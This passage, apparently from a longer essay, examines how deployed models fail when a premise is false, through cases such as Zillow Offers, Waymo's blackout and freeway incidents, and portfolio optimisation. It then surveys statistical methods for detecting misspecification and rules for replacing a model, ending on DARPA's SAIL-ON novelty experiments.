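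The car, a Volvo, also had its own simpler emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British test with a real car and a dummy also found that the system avoided the collision or greatly reduced the speed. This shows only that a much simpler system might have saved her. It isn't a reversal in the strict sense, because the Volvo system had its own sensors as well as its own model.

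### Zillow's house prices

Zillow, an American property website, started buying houses in 2018 through a programme called Zillow Offers. It renovated the houses and resold them, so its profit depended on predicting what each house would sell for several months later.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow's home-buying programme bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Zillow then wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy. In November it closed the programme and cut a quarter of its staff.

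The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each house bought that quarter. *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (National Mortgage Professional, 2021) reported that the company wanted to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. The error was therefore very roughly 8% of the price.

When Zillow stopped making offers in October, it blamed a backlog of renovations and a lack of capacity. Two weeks later, its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". According to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company had decided that it was too hard to forecast prices more than six months ahead and that the business needed too much capital. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow had misread the pandemic market and overpaid.

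These explanations are compatible. A backlog keeps houses unsold for longer, so the company has to forecast further ahead. If the model's estimate of monthly price growth is half a percentage point too high, a house sold after three months brings in about 1.5% less than predicted, and one sold after six months about 3% less.

Unpredictability can also cause losses even when estimates are unbiased. Suppose Zillow's offers were right on average but had normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5%, and each owner knew the true value and accepted only offers above it. Zillow would then overpay by 4% on average for the houses it bought. If the market became harder to predict and the standard deviation doubled, the overpayment would double too. This resembles the optimiser's curse, except that the sellers do the selecting.

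Buying more houses averages out a company's random valuation errors, but not an error that affects every house in the same direction. If every valuation is off by $20,000 in a random direction, the average error over 7,000 houses is about $240. But if the whole market turns out 5% weaker than the model predicted, the company loses $20,000 on every house, or $140 million in all.

The premise was therefore something like "we know how far our forecasts can be wrong", and by Zillow's own explanation it was false. It is less clear whether the pricing model itself rested on a false premise or had too little data about an unusual market. It is also unclear whether another company could have done better. Opendoor, Zillow's largest competitor, kept buying houses after Zillow stopped, but it made heavy losses when the market weakened in 2022.

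The warning sign was the gap between the prices Zillow expected and those it could get, and a statistical alarm on that gap might have gone off earlier. Slow sales made the gap harder to detect, because the error in a forecast can't be measured until the house is sold. A company that buys three houses for each one it sells commits most of its money before it learns how accurate its forecasts were.

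### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On Saturday, 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. This was the right rule, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes how some cars stopped and blocked junctions. The company suspended the service until Sunday evening.

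Waymo gave its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). A car that reached a traffic light that was out sometimes requested confirmation before crossing. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited for responses on streets that were already jammed.

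A queue can go from harmless to serious with little warning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company can answer 40 requests a minute. In a small power cut that produces 30 requests a minute, nearly every car gets an answer at once. A power cut half as large again produces 45, so the queue grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to answer. The company would have seen no sign of this delay in the first power cut, just as the warehouse's 20 units were enough until a delivery took longer than two days.

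The false premise that help would always come quickly was part of the procedure, not the cars' model of the road. The harm also came from a precaution, since stopping to ask is sensible for one car on a quiet street but raises the risk of gridlock when many cars do it together. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, called the scale of the disruption concerning in a report by Fortune (2025).

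Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The problem would have been hard to foresee from any single car's record, but the growth of the fleet was a better warning because more cars would send more requests during the same power cut.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars had clearer warnings of the roadworks they drove into. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists 13 cases from that spring. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned freeway roadworks. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

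The notice gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the roadworks, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The first is an error in the model of the road. The second resembles a wrong goal, because the software can correctly register that a lane is closed and still rank entering it above staying near another hazard. A better map of closures would correct only the first.

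Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated the software to recognise roadworks better and give them higher priority, and returned to freeways on 25 June. In the autumn, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Starting on 11 November, California banned Waymo from its freeways, citing "recurring incursions" despite the company's corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no cars collided at the Burlingame site. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, the second such halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

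Days later, the company filed two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). They covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One again concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

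Here the company had the signal and acted on it. Its new premise, that the June update covered the ways a freeway lane might be closed, then also proved false. KataGo's developers similarly trained it against one version of the ring attack, and it lost to others. The public accounts do not establish whether the November cars failed for the same reason as those in May, so the comparison may make the update look better or worse than it was.

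### What 271 million miles can show

A list of incidents is a poor guide to how safe the cars are, because journeys that go well don't make the news. Waymo reports that its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In September the company reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

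An independent study by IIHS, an American institute funded by insurers, supports the company. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. The reduction was 81% for crashes with injuries, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The institute also criticised how the federal government collects data on automated vehicles.

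This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the roads where they operate. But it provides almost no evidence about any particular premise, because rare conditions hardly affect an average. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes through a lane closure, and a car is ten times as likely to injure someone there as elsewhere. The extra risk would raise total injuries by less than 0.1%. A car that enters a closed lane and leaves it without hitting anyone does not appear in the injury figures.

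The comparison with human drivers doesn't test for a reversal either, because they have a different model from Waymo's and sometimes drive tired or drunk. To find out whether better planning made the closures more or less dangerous, Waymo would have to run a weaker planner with the same model on the same roads, or in a simulation of them.

Outsiders also depend on Waymo for much of what they know. After the power cut, a commentary from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society argued that the company should be much more forthcoming about its incidents, which included failures to stop for school buses. In the Tempe case, by contrast, federal investigators had the car's data and could establish what the software predicted at each moment.

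### Optimised portfolios and an equal split

Investment allows a better comparison, because anyone can calculate what a different rule would have earned from the same past returns. The investments are simulated rather than deployed, but they use real prices.

The standard method, from the economist Harry Markowitz, chooses the portfolio with the highest score:

score = expected return − (γ/2) × variance of the return

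Here γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. The optimiser needs estimates of every asset's average return and of how those returns vary together. A much simpler rule, which requires no estimates, is to put the same amount of money into each asset.

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 optimising rules with an equal split of money across assets, using seven sets of monthly returns. Many of the rules guarded against estimation error, for example by pulling estimates towards a common value or forbidding bets that an asset will fall. None was consistently better than the equal split on return relative to risk, on the guaranteed return an investor would accept instead, or on the amount of trading.

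The figures for American industry sectors show how the basic method fails. They are monthly Sharpe ratios, which divide the average return above a safe investment by its standard deviation:

| Rule | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Optimised with hindsight, using the whole record | 0.38 |
| Equal split | 0.19 |
| Optimised each month, using only past returns | 0.08 |

With perfect knowledge of the averages, optimising would have doubled the ratio. With estimates from the previous ten years, it more than halved it.

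A small example shows why. Take two shares that really have the same average return, with a standard deviation of 20% a year and a correlation of 0.9. The best portfolio holds equal amounts of both. The optimiser instead sets the difference between the two holdings, as a share of the investor's wealth, to

(difference in estimated average returns) / (γ × variance × (1 − correlation))

If γ is 3, the denominator is 3 × 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.012. After ten years of data, the estimated averages will typically differ by about 2.8 percentage points through luck alone. The optimiser's holding of one share then exceeds its holding of the other by 0.028/0.012 ≈ 2.3 times the investor's wealth. This gap grows as the shares become more alike, even though their true averages are the same.

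This is estimation error, which can occur even when the model's premises are true. DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the basic method and its extensions would need to beat the equal split if the model were right and returns always followed the same distribution. With figures typical of the American stock market, they would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data for 25 assets and about 6,000 months (500 years) for 50.

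No investor can wait 250 years, and companies, laws and currencies change so much over that time that returns from the beginning of the record would be little help in predicting the next month's. A longer record reduces estimation error but relies more heavily on the premise that the distribution of returns never changes. The historical comparison can't separate estimation error from the error caused by a false premise, because both affect results on real returns, whereas the calculation isolates estimation error.

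Later work challenged the conclusion that optimising isn't worth the trouble. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, attributed the poor results to estimating average returns from short recent periods. With longer records, or with simple assumptions in place of estimates, their optimised portfolios usually beat the equal split. Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, argued that the original comparison put the basic method at a disadvantage by having it aim for very high returns, which led to extreme positions. They found that rules that trade little and adjust holdings mainly to changes in risk could beat the equal split even after high trading costs.

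The original results still come closest to a reversal among these cases, since an equal split, which involves no optimising, often beat rules that optimised a great deal. But the equal split ignores the model's estimates altogether, so it is not a weaker search through the same model. *Markowitz Meets Talmud* (Tu and Zhou, 2011) tested a compromise that put part of the money into an equal split and part into an optimised portfolio. In most of its tests, the mixture beat both the optimised rule and the equal split, which suggests that the estimates contained useful information but the optimised rule relied on them too much.

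## Tests of a model's premises and rules for when to replace it

Uber's operators routinely encountered people crossing the road away from crosswalks, and Zillow could compare its forecasts with the prices its houses sold for. Observations like these become a test when someone specifies in advance what the model predicts, how large a discrepancy counts as evidence against it, and what to do if the discrepancy gets that large. Statisticians have good methods for measuring discrepancies, but there is less agreement on rules for acting on them. Even a direct comparison with the truth can fail to expose some false premises.

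### Comparing real data with simulated data

A model that gives probabilities for outcomes can also generate artificial data. If its premises are right, the artificial data should look like the real data. George Box based a method of criticising models on this idea in 1980, Donald Rubin adapted it in 1984 to models already fitted to data, and Andrew Gelman and colleagues later extended it. The method has four steps:

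1. Fit the model to the real data.
2. Use the fitted model to simulate many data sets of the same size. A Bayesian also varies the parameters between simulations, to reflect the remaining uncertainty about them.
3. Choose a summary, such as the average or the largest value, and calculate it for the real data and for each simulated data set.
4. Find the share of simulations in which the summary is at least as extreme as the real one. A very small share is evidence against the model.

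Suppose the van software models crossing times as normally distributed. Its winter record contains 90 crossings that took 5 minutes and 10 that took 55 minutes because the bridge was shut. The fitted distribution has a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 15 minutes.

| Summary | Real record | Simulated records of 100 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| Average crossing | 10 minutes | About 10 minutes |
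| Longest crossing | 55 minutes | 55 minutes or more in 13% of them |
| Crossings between 15 and 45 minutes | None | About 36 |

The average can't reveal the false premise, because fitting the model makes the averages match. The longest crossing looks only slightly unusual, because the closures also inflated the standard deviation. The third summary clearly shows the problem, because a normal distribution can't produce two separate groups of crossings with nothing in between. A quarter of the simulated crossings also take less than zero minutes. The result of a predictive check therefore depends on whether somebody chose a summary that the false premise affects.

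The check is also lenient, because the model has already been fitted to the data it is checked against. Holding back some data for the check avoids this. But neither version would reveal a fault in the model if all the data came from summer, when the bridge never closed.

### Testing the assumptions themselves

An ordinary hypothesis test compares settings inside a model, for instance whether the average crossing takes five minutes or six. Spanos (2023), in *Statistical Model Validation*, contrasts this with misspecification testing, which looks for departures from the model that no setting allows. Spanos argues that analysts should test for misspecification before they draw any conclusions from ordinary hypothesis tests.

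A close fit to the data is poor evidence that a model's premises are true. In each of 10,000 runs simulated by Spanos and McGuirk, one quantity depended on another with a slope of 0.5 and also rose steadily over time. A regression that left out the rise estimated the slope at almost 2. Tests that should have rejected the true values of the slope and the intercept 5% of the time rejected them in at least 77% of runs with 50 observations and 97% with 100. Yet the regression accounted for 98% or more of the variation in the data. In runs without the rise, the same regression was correct but accounted for only 25%.

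Tests aimed at a single assumption can narrow down what is wrong with a model. Spanos compares two sets of 100 observations with nearly the same average and spread, using a model that assumes the observations are independent and normally distributed. A runs test counts unbroken stretches of similar values, and independent data should have about 51. One data set has 50 and the other has 32, which is far too few to be chance. Both pass a test for the normal distribution, so the assumption that fails for the second set is independence. Spanos suggests a model in which each value depends on the one before.

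The order of the data can affect what a test detects. Spanos describes a set of exam scores that look independent in alphabetical order but rise and fall in irregular waves when arranged by seat, because the students had copied from their neighbours. No statistical test of the alphabetical list, however sophisticated, could have revealed the copying.

Spanos warns that passing a test doesn't establish that the model is right, because the test may be poor at detecting the actual error. Nor does a failed test establish that the proposed alternative is right, since other alternatives might explain the failure too. Spanos also considers it worse to miss a false premise than to reject a true one, because an analyst who rejects a good model can correct the mistake when choosing the next model. That is reasonable for someone analysing a fixed data set, but less so for a self-driving car, where a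 false alarm can mean braking hard in traffic.

Economists often skip such tests. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025) reviewed recent articles in the *American Economic Review* that use the generalised method of moments, which fits a model by matching several of its predicted averages to the data, and found little formal specification testing. They think this is because researchers widely accept that their models are misspecified, so a test would only confirm what they already believe. But misspecification makes the choice of estimator matter more. If no parameter values match all the averages, different estimators give different answers, however much data there is.

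### Checking after every observation

An agent that is already acting can't wait for a complete data set before testing its model. But each time it repeats an ordinary test as observations arrive, it adds another chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm on a single check has about a 19% chance of at least one over ten evenly spaced checks. *Learning and Model Validation* (Cho and Kasa, 2015) points out that such a test, with a fixed threshold, is certain to reject a true model eventually if it is repeated forever.

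Some tests avoid this problem. Take the betting agent, whose model allows only a 0.9 or a 0.4 chance of heads when the real chance is 0.6. The best allowed value is 0.4, and a test can compare it with 0.6:

evidence = (probability of the tosses if the chance is 0.6) / (probability if it is 0.4) = 1.5^(heads − tails)

Each head multiplies the evidence by 1.5 and each tail divides it by 1.5. The natural logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of 0.2 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.081 per toss, which is the KL divergence of the real coin from the model. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so at that rate a hundredfold ratio takes about 57 tosses. Because the evidence moves in jumps, it passes 100 when heads lead by 12, which takes 60 tosses on average. Evidence against 0.9 builds up faster, at about 0.31 per toss on the same logarithmic scale.

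The ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the model at odds that would be fair if the model were true. Fair odds give no expected profit, and in 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved that, if the model is true, the gambler's chance of ever multiplying the money by 100 is at most 1 in 100. In this example, the exact chance is (2/3)¹², or 0.8%, if the chance of heads really is 0.4. Ville's limit holds over any number of tosses, so the agent can check after every toss and stop whenever it likes.

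Statisticians now call a quantity like this an e-value, meaning that it is never negative and its average is at most 1 if the model is true. For a model with several settings, the evidence against the model is the ratio for the setting that explains the data best, so a large value counts against every setting.

The figure of 57 tosses is for an agent that knows in advance to test for a 0.6 chance of heads. An agent without that knowledge can divide the gambler's starting money evenly among all possible chances of heads from 0 to 1. The guarantee still holds, because an average of e-values is an e-value. If 60% of tosses land heads, the evidence reaches 100 after about 82 tosses, about 25 more than when the agent knows to test for 0.6.

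This version still tests only for a different chance of heads. A machine that repeatedly produced two heads and then three tails would always pass, because 40% of its results are heads. A runs test designed to catch such a pattern would detect it quickly, but only if somebody thought to look for one.

### False alarms and detection delay

A model can also become false after working well for years. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.4 for a thousand tosses and then changes to 0.6. Tails lead by about 200 when the change happens, so the simple ratio takes another thousand tosses to return to its starting value.

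The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, corrects this by never letting the count fall below zero:

new count = max(0, old count + evidence from the latest observation)

With this coin, the count can rise by one for each head and fall by one for each tail. The agent raises an alarm when it reaches a chosen level. These are the average results, assuming that the count is at zero when the change happens:

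| Alarm level | Tosses to detect the change | Tosses between false alarms if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30 | 330 |
| 12 | 50 | 1,870 |
| 18 | 80 | 22,000 |
| 23 | 105 | 168,000 |

Raising the level from 18 to 23 adds only 25 tosses to the delay but makes false alarms less than a seventh as frequent. The best level depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If an agent bets 1 on tails at every toss, its total loss equals the lead of heads over tails, so it loses 12 by waiting for a lead of 12. Uber made the same kind of choice when it set a one-second wait before braking.

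An agent can lose more from a small error in its model than from a large one, because the small error can take longer to detect. If the highest chance of heads the model allowed were 0.49 and the real chance were 0.51, an agent betting on tails would lose only 0.02 a toss on average. But the evidence would not reach 100 until heads led by 116. That would take about 5,800 tosses, and the agent would have lost 116 by then, compared with 12 for the larger error.

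These calculations require probabilities for each outcome, which many deployed systems don't provide. Conformal martingales, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2003, need only a score for how strange each observation is, such as the size of a forecasting error. If nothing has changed, each new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of scores so far. A gambler can bet that new errors will be unusually large. If p is the share of errors at least as large as the latest one, multiplying the gambler's money by 2(1 − p) each time is a fair bet when nothing has changed. If a company has a long record of house sales and its new errors all fall in the largest tenth, the gambler's money grows a hundredfold after about eight sales.

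A conformal martingale can warn that a model has got worse, but not that it has been wrong from the start, because in that case its new errors are no larger than its old ones and the gambler wins nothing. It also raises an alarm for harmless changes, such as a new mix of customers whose results the model predicts just as well. In 2025 Prinster and colleagues published a version for deployed AI models that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and is designed to raise an alarm only for harmful ones.

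None of these methods can use a result before it arrives, so Zillow's slow sales would have delayed even an ideal test.

### When to abandon a model

Ortoleva's *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2012) describes an agent that assigns weights to a list of possible sets of beliefs and acts on the set with the highest weight. If the latest news had a probability above some threshold under those beliefs, the agent updates them by Bayes' rule. Otherwise it updates all the weights in light of the news and adopts the set that now has the highest weight. This rule also covers news that had zero probability under the old beliefs, where Bayes' rule is undefined.

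The rule's result depends on how many observations the agent evaluates at once. The betting agent gives every toss a probability of at least 0.4, so with a threshold of 1% no single toss would make it reconsider. But it gives any exact sequence of ten tosses a probability of at most 0.6%, so if it evaluates ten tosses at a time, it will reconsider after every batch. Comparing the model with a rival avoids this problem, because a long sequence is improbable under both.

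Cho and Kasa study a simpler loop based on how central banks work. An agent has several models and suspects all of them are wrong. Each period, it tests the model in use and keeps it as long as it passes. When the model fails, the agent picks a model at random, usually favouring those that have forecast well. A newly adopted model gets a lenient test at first, because it needs time to adjust to the data its own policy produces.

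The main example is a central bank that believes it can reduce unemployment by raising inflation. In reality only unexpected inflation reduces unemployment, and the public comes to expect whatever the bank does. If this is the bank's only model, it settles at 5% inflation. Now and then a run of chance events makes the trade-off look weaker, so the bank cuts inflation. The cut makes the trade-off look weaker still, and inflation falls to zero. The bank then gradually rediscovers the trade-off and raises inflation again.

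Cho and Kasa give the bank a second model, in which there is no trade-off between inflation and unemployment. If the bank averages the two models by Bayes' rule, it ends up certain of the first, which is the harmful one. This happens because unexpected inflation does affect unemployment, so the second model is also slightly wrong, and the first fits that pattern better. If the bank instead tests its model and replaces it when it fails, it does well, because the next fall to zero inflation makes the first model fail and the bank switches to the second. Cho and Kasa estimate that the first model should fail about once in 105 periods and the second about once in 300,000, so the bank almost never switches back.

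If the agent adjusts its parameters slowly enough, one model comes to dominate, which means that the agent uses it nearly all the time. The expected time until a model fails grows roughly as

exp(V/ε)

where ε is the speed of adjustment and V measures how hard it is for chance to push the model's estimates away from their usual values. The model with the highest V dominates. If two models have V of 0.1 and 0.2 and ε is 0.01, the agent spends about 22,000 times as long with the second.

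The dominant model need not be true, or even the one that fits best. In another example, the bank chooses between two wrong models of the trade-off. The first treats inflation as the cause of unemployment, and the second treats unemployment as the cause of inflation. The second leads to higher inflation with the same average unemployment, but it dominates because its estimates are more precise and chance rarely disturbs them. Cho and Kasa note that a test based on results instead of fit would favour the first.

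### Caution that grows with the misfit

An agent doesn't have to choose between trusting its model and abandoning it. Lanzani has it keep the model but act more cautiously the worse the model fits. Under the Hansen–Sargent criterion, λ sets the agent's level of caution. Lanzani lets it change over time:

λ = (average misfit per observation) / c

The misfit is the logarithm of how many times more probable the data are under the best distribution in a much less restricted set than under the best allowed model. The constant c determines how much misfit the agent tolerates.

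For the betting agent, the average misfit approaches the earlier figure of 0.081. The agent stops betting on tails when λ exceeds ln 1.5, or about 0.405, so in the long run it stops if c is below 0.081/0.405 = 0.2. If the chance of heads really were 0.4, the misfit would shrink towards zero and the agent would go on making the profitable bet. No constant λ could make the agent refuse the bet in the first case and accept it in the second.

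Lanzani proves a general version of this. For any margin of error, there is a value of c at which the agent's long-run average is at most that margin below what its safest action guarantees, and at most that margin below the best possible if its model is right or close enough. The proof has two conditions:

- The same setting of the model fits best whatever the agent does.
- If a sequence of settings approaches the best one in its predictions about one action, it does so for every other action too.

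The first condition is the more restrictive. It holds for the coin, whose outcome doesn't depend on the bet, but not for an agent that learns about an option only by choosing it. The right c also varies between decision problems.

Rules that react to misfit much more weakly or strongly than this fail on some problems. If caution grows too slowly, the agent eventually acts as if it had no doubts. If the agent divides the total misfit by the square root of the number of observations rather than by the number itself, even a small permanent misfit eventually makes it prepare for the worst outcome its models allow. Lanzani compares this overreaction to expecting a small sample to match the true odds exactly.

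The coin also shows a weakness in using fit to set caution, which is that misfit measures how wrong the model is but not whether the error hurts the agent. To make the agent give up every losing bet in the long run, including those on a coin that lands heads just over half the time, c has to be about 0.05. But if the real chance of heads is 0.3, the agent with this c also declines to bet, because its model is wrong by 0.1 and the misfit raises λ to 0.43. A bet on tails would have won an average of 0.4 a round, twice what the model predicted.

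An agent may also alternate between caution and confidence. In Lanzani's version of the central bank, the bank's models fit the results of a conservative policy well, so the bank becomes less worried that they are wrong and tries a more aggressive policy. The models fit the results of that policy badly, and the bank returns to a conservative one.

### How a wrong model can survive comparison with the truth

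If a model correctly predicts everything the agent sees, the misfit and the caution are both zero. The worker who misjudged the tax rate could be in this position. That worker had no better model for comparison, so the example leaves open whether having the true model available would help.

*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) shows that an agent may keep a wrong model even when it tests that model against a rival. The agent uses one model and keeps the rival in reserve. It calculates the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable all the data so far are under the rival than under the current model, and switches if the factor exceeds a threshold. Statisticians often treat a factor of 20 as strong evidence. The agent can switch back later by the same rule.

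Ba's example is an artist whose average sales are

(effort + talent) × demand

Effort can be 0, 1 or 2 and costs effort × (effort + 0.5). The artist's real talent is 1 and the real demand is 2, but the artist believes the talent is 2 and has to estimate demand from sales. With no effort, sales average 2. An artist with a talent of 2 would sell that much if demand were 1, so the artist concludes demand is 1.

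| Effort | Real average sales | Real value after the cost of effort | Value the artist expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | −1 |

The artist sees no reason to make an effort and sells as much as expected. A rival model with the correct talent and demand predicts the same sales at zero effort, so the artist can't tell from these sales which model is correct.

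Underconfidence leads to a different result. An artist who believes in a talent of 0 and puts in an effort of 1 sells 4, infers a demand of 4 and raises the effort to 2. The artist then sells 6, infers a demand of 3 and returns to an effort of 1, which is better at that demand. No single value of demand fits both results, so the artist eventually adopts the true model, however high the threshold for switching.

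Ba proves that a model can survive against every possible rival, including the true one, if it meets two conditions. The first is that it has a stable self-confirming equilibrium, like the overconfident artist's zero effort. Stable means that an agent who used only this model would have some chance of eventually taking only the actions in that equilibrium. The second condition concerns the agent's initial beliefs. The parameter values that support such equilibria must have a combined starting weight of at least

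1 / (switching threshold)

With a threshold of 20, the artist must initially give a weight of at least 5% to a demand of 1, or some rival would repeatedly displace the model. At zero effort, a demand of 1 makes the data exactly as probable as the truth does. The artist's model as a whole therefore makes the data at least 5% as probable, so the Bayes factor in favour of the truth can't exceed 20.

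A model survives here if the agent has some chance of keeping it for ever, even if this is not certain. The exact weight also assumes the model contains no traps, such as an action after which the agent stops learning about the model's parameters.

The second condition can favour a false model over a true one. A true model with many possible settings spreads its initial weight thinly, while a simple false model may concentrate its weight on the settings where it fits. Ba applies this to people who choose their news sources without fully recognising how biased the reports are. A crude view of politics with only two sides can then permanently replace a correct one.

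*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example from finance. Investors who are extremely pessimistic about the stock market stay out of it and never collect the evidence that would correct them, while extreme optimists trade and learn. Caution can create the same problem. The betting agent can watch the coin without betting, but an agent that has to take part in order to learn may miss evidence when it stays out to avoid losses.

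Changing the comparison rule does not solve the problem. The *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"* (Ba, 2025) considers an agent that compares models only by their best-fitting settings and ignores the initial weights. Under this rule, a rival that contains all the current model's settings and some others can never fit worse, so an agent that switches to it never switches back. If there is no limit on the number of settings a rival can have, any model can be replaced, even the true one.

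### Which premise failed, and what should replace it?

Suppose the warehouse runs out of stock, which should be impossible according to its model. The delivery may have been late, customers may have bought more than usual, or the stock records may have been wrong. The shortage shows that at least one premise is false but not which one. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem made this point about scientific experiments in 1906. A prediction follows from many assumptions together, so a failed prediction shows only that they can't all be true.

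A warehouse can narrow down which of its model's premises is false by recording delivery times, daily sales and stock counts separately and testing each. But every additional test adds a chance of a false alarm. If all the premises are true, twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of rejecting at least one. Stricter thresholds reduce this risk, but they also make false premises slower to detect.

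With enough data, an agent will also reject premises that do no harm. If the real chance of heads is 0.401 instead of 0.4, the evidence against the premise will reach 100 after about two million tosses, although the best bet hasn't changed. The agent could instead test whether its results match its expectations. The betting agent expects to gain 0.2 a round but loses 0.2, which is worth investigating. This test can't help the worker or the overconfident artist, however, because they get what they expect and miss something better.

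Even an agent that knows which premise is false may not improve by dropping it. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) studies a population in which a few people adopt a broader model and the models that lead to better results spread. The broader model may fit the data better and still lead to a worse action. One reason is that when people drop one false assumption and keep others, their estimates can shift too far in the direction the assumption had blocked, leading them to overshoot the best action.

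All these rules also choose from a list that somebody has already written. Ortoleva's agent has a list of beliefs, Ba's has a rival model, and in Cho and Kasa's account theorists supply the bank with models. Armstrong (2025) reviews the usual approach in statistics, which is to expand a doubtful model into one that the analyst can defend as correct. The van company could do this by letting the bridge be open or shut, but only if someone has thought of closures. A longer list isn't always better. Ba finds that if the number of rivals is unlimited, the agent may drop even the true model, because one of the rivals will fit the random variation in the data better.

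When people revise a wrong model, they seem to consider mainly models similar to the one they have. Fudenberg and Lanzani cite an experiment by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel in which people with wrong models saw evidence they couldn't explain. The participants made small adjustments but typically didn't arrive at the correct model. Experiments with systems that write and revise their own models could test whether computer agents can do better.

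### Experimenting on purpose

An agent whose own actions hide its mistake could act differently now and then. This would work for the overconfident artist, who expects sales of 3 at an effort of 1 but gets 4 on average. Under Ba's rule, an agent that keeps taking actions outside the equilibrium gathers evidence without limit and must eventually give up the false model if the true one is available.

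If sales vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1, each trial adds 0.5 to the logarithm of the evidence ratio, so reaching a ratio of 100 takes about nine trials. An artist who makes one trial every ten periods reaches that ratio in about 90 periods, and one who makes a trial every hundred periods needs about 900. If the artist's beliefs were right, each trial would lose 0.5, so experimenting every tenth period would lose an average of 0.05 a period for as long as it continued.

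The worker has a harder decision. The tax rate in Lanzani's example varies so much by chance that the worker would need about 147 periods of low effort to collect the same amount of evidence. The worker believes that each period would bring a loss of 0.1, or about 15 in total, which is as much as the worker earns in 25 periods after allowing for effort. Each period would actually bring a gain of 0.15, but the worker has to decide using the model that is in doubt, and under that model the experiment looks like a waste.

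The worker may have easier ways to get evidence, such as reading the tax schedule or asking a colleague who earns less. Fudenberg and Lanzani describe a population in which a few people with a different model try something new. Even if these people do worse, their results can show the others that a better action exists. False beliefs last longer in a closed group whose members all want the same things, because they all do the same things and produce the same data.

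Experiments are least useful for testing the premises that matter most in an emergency. Cho and Kasa remark that the people who run economies rarely conduct explicit experiments. A car company can't test its software on real pedestrians. It can use dummies and simulations, as Uber and Volvo did, but a simulation has premises of its own. The van company can't shut the bridge as an experiment, but it can ask the bridge's operator how often the bridge closes.

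## Experiments with agents that test and revise their models

An agent that follows the statistical rules for switching models chooses from a ready-made list, but some experimental agents work out a replacement for a false premise themselves. Researchers study these agents in games and simulators, where they can change a rule of the environment without warning and measure how well the agent recovers.

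### DARPA's hidden changes

In February 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme called SAIL-ON, short for Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty. DARPA (2019) said that AI did well at games with rigid rules, such as Go and chess, but coped poorly with the changing conditions that troops face.

The programme ran until 2023. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. Ten teams built agents and six teams tested them, and the testers kept their changes secret from the builders. In earlier research the same people had often done both jobs, so the changes did not really surprise them.

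The testers sorted possible changes into eight types and illustrated them with chess. For example, captured pieces might return to the board after a delay, or all the pieces might move forward one square every three turns. The agents' actual tasks included Angry Birds, Monopoly, Minecraft and balancing a pole on a cart.

Each trial began with the ordinary game, which then changed at a point the agent didn't know in advance. The testers recorded false alarms and detection delay. They also compared each agent with a strong conventional agent that couldn't adapt. One score divided the adaptive agent's results after the change by the conventional agent's results before it. If the conventional agent won 80% of games before the change and the adaptive agent won 60% after it, the score would be 0.75.

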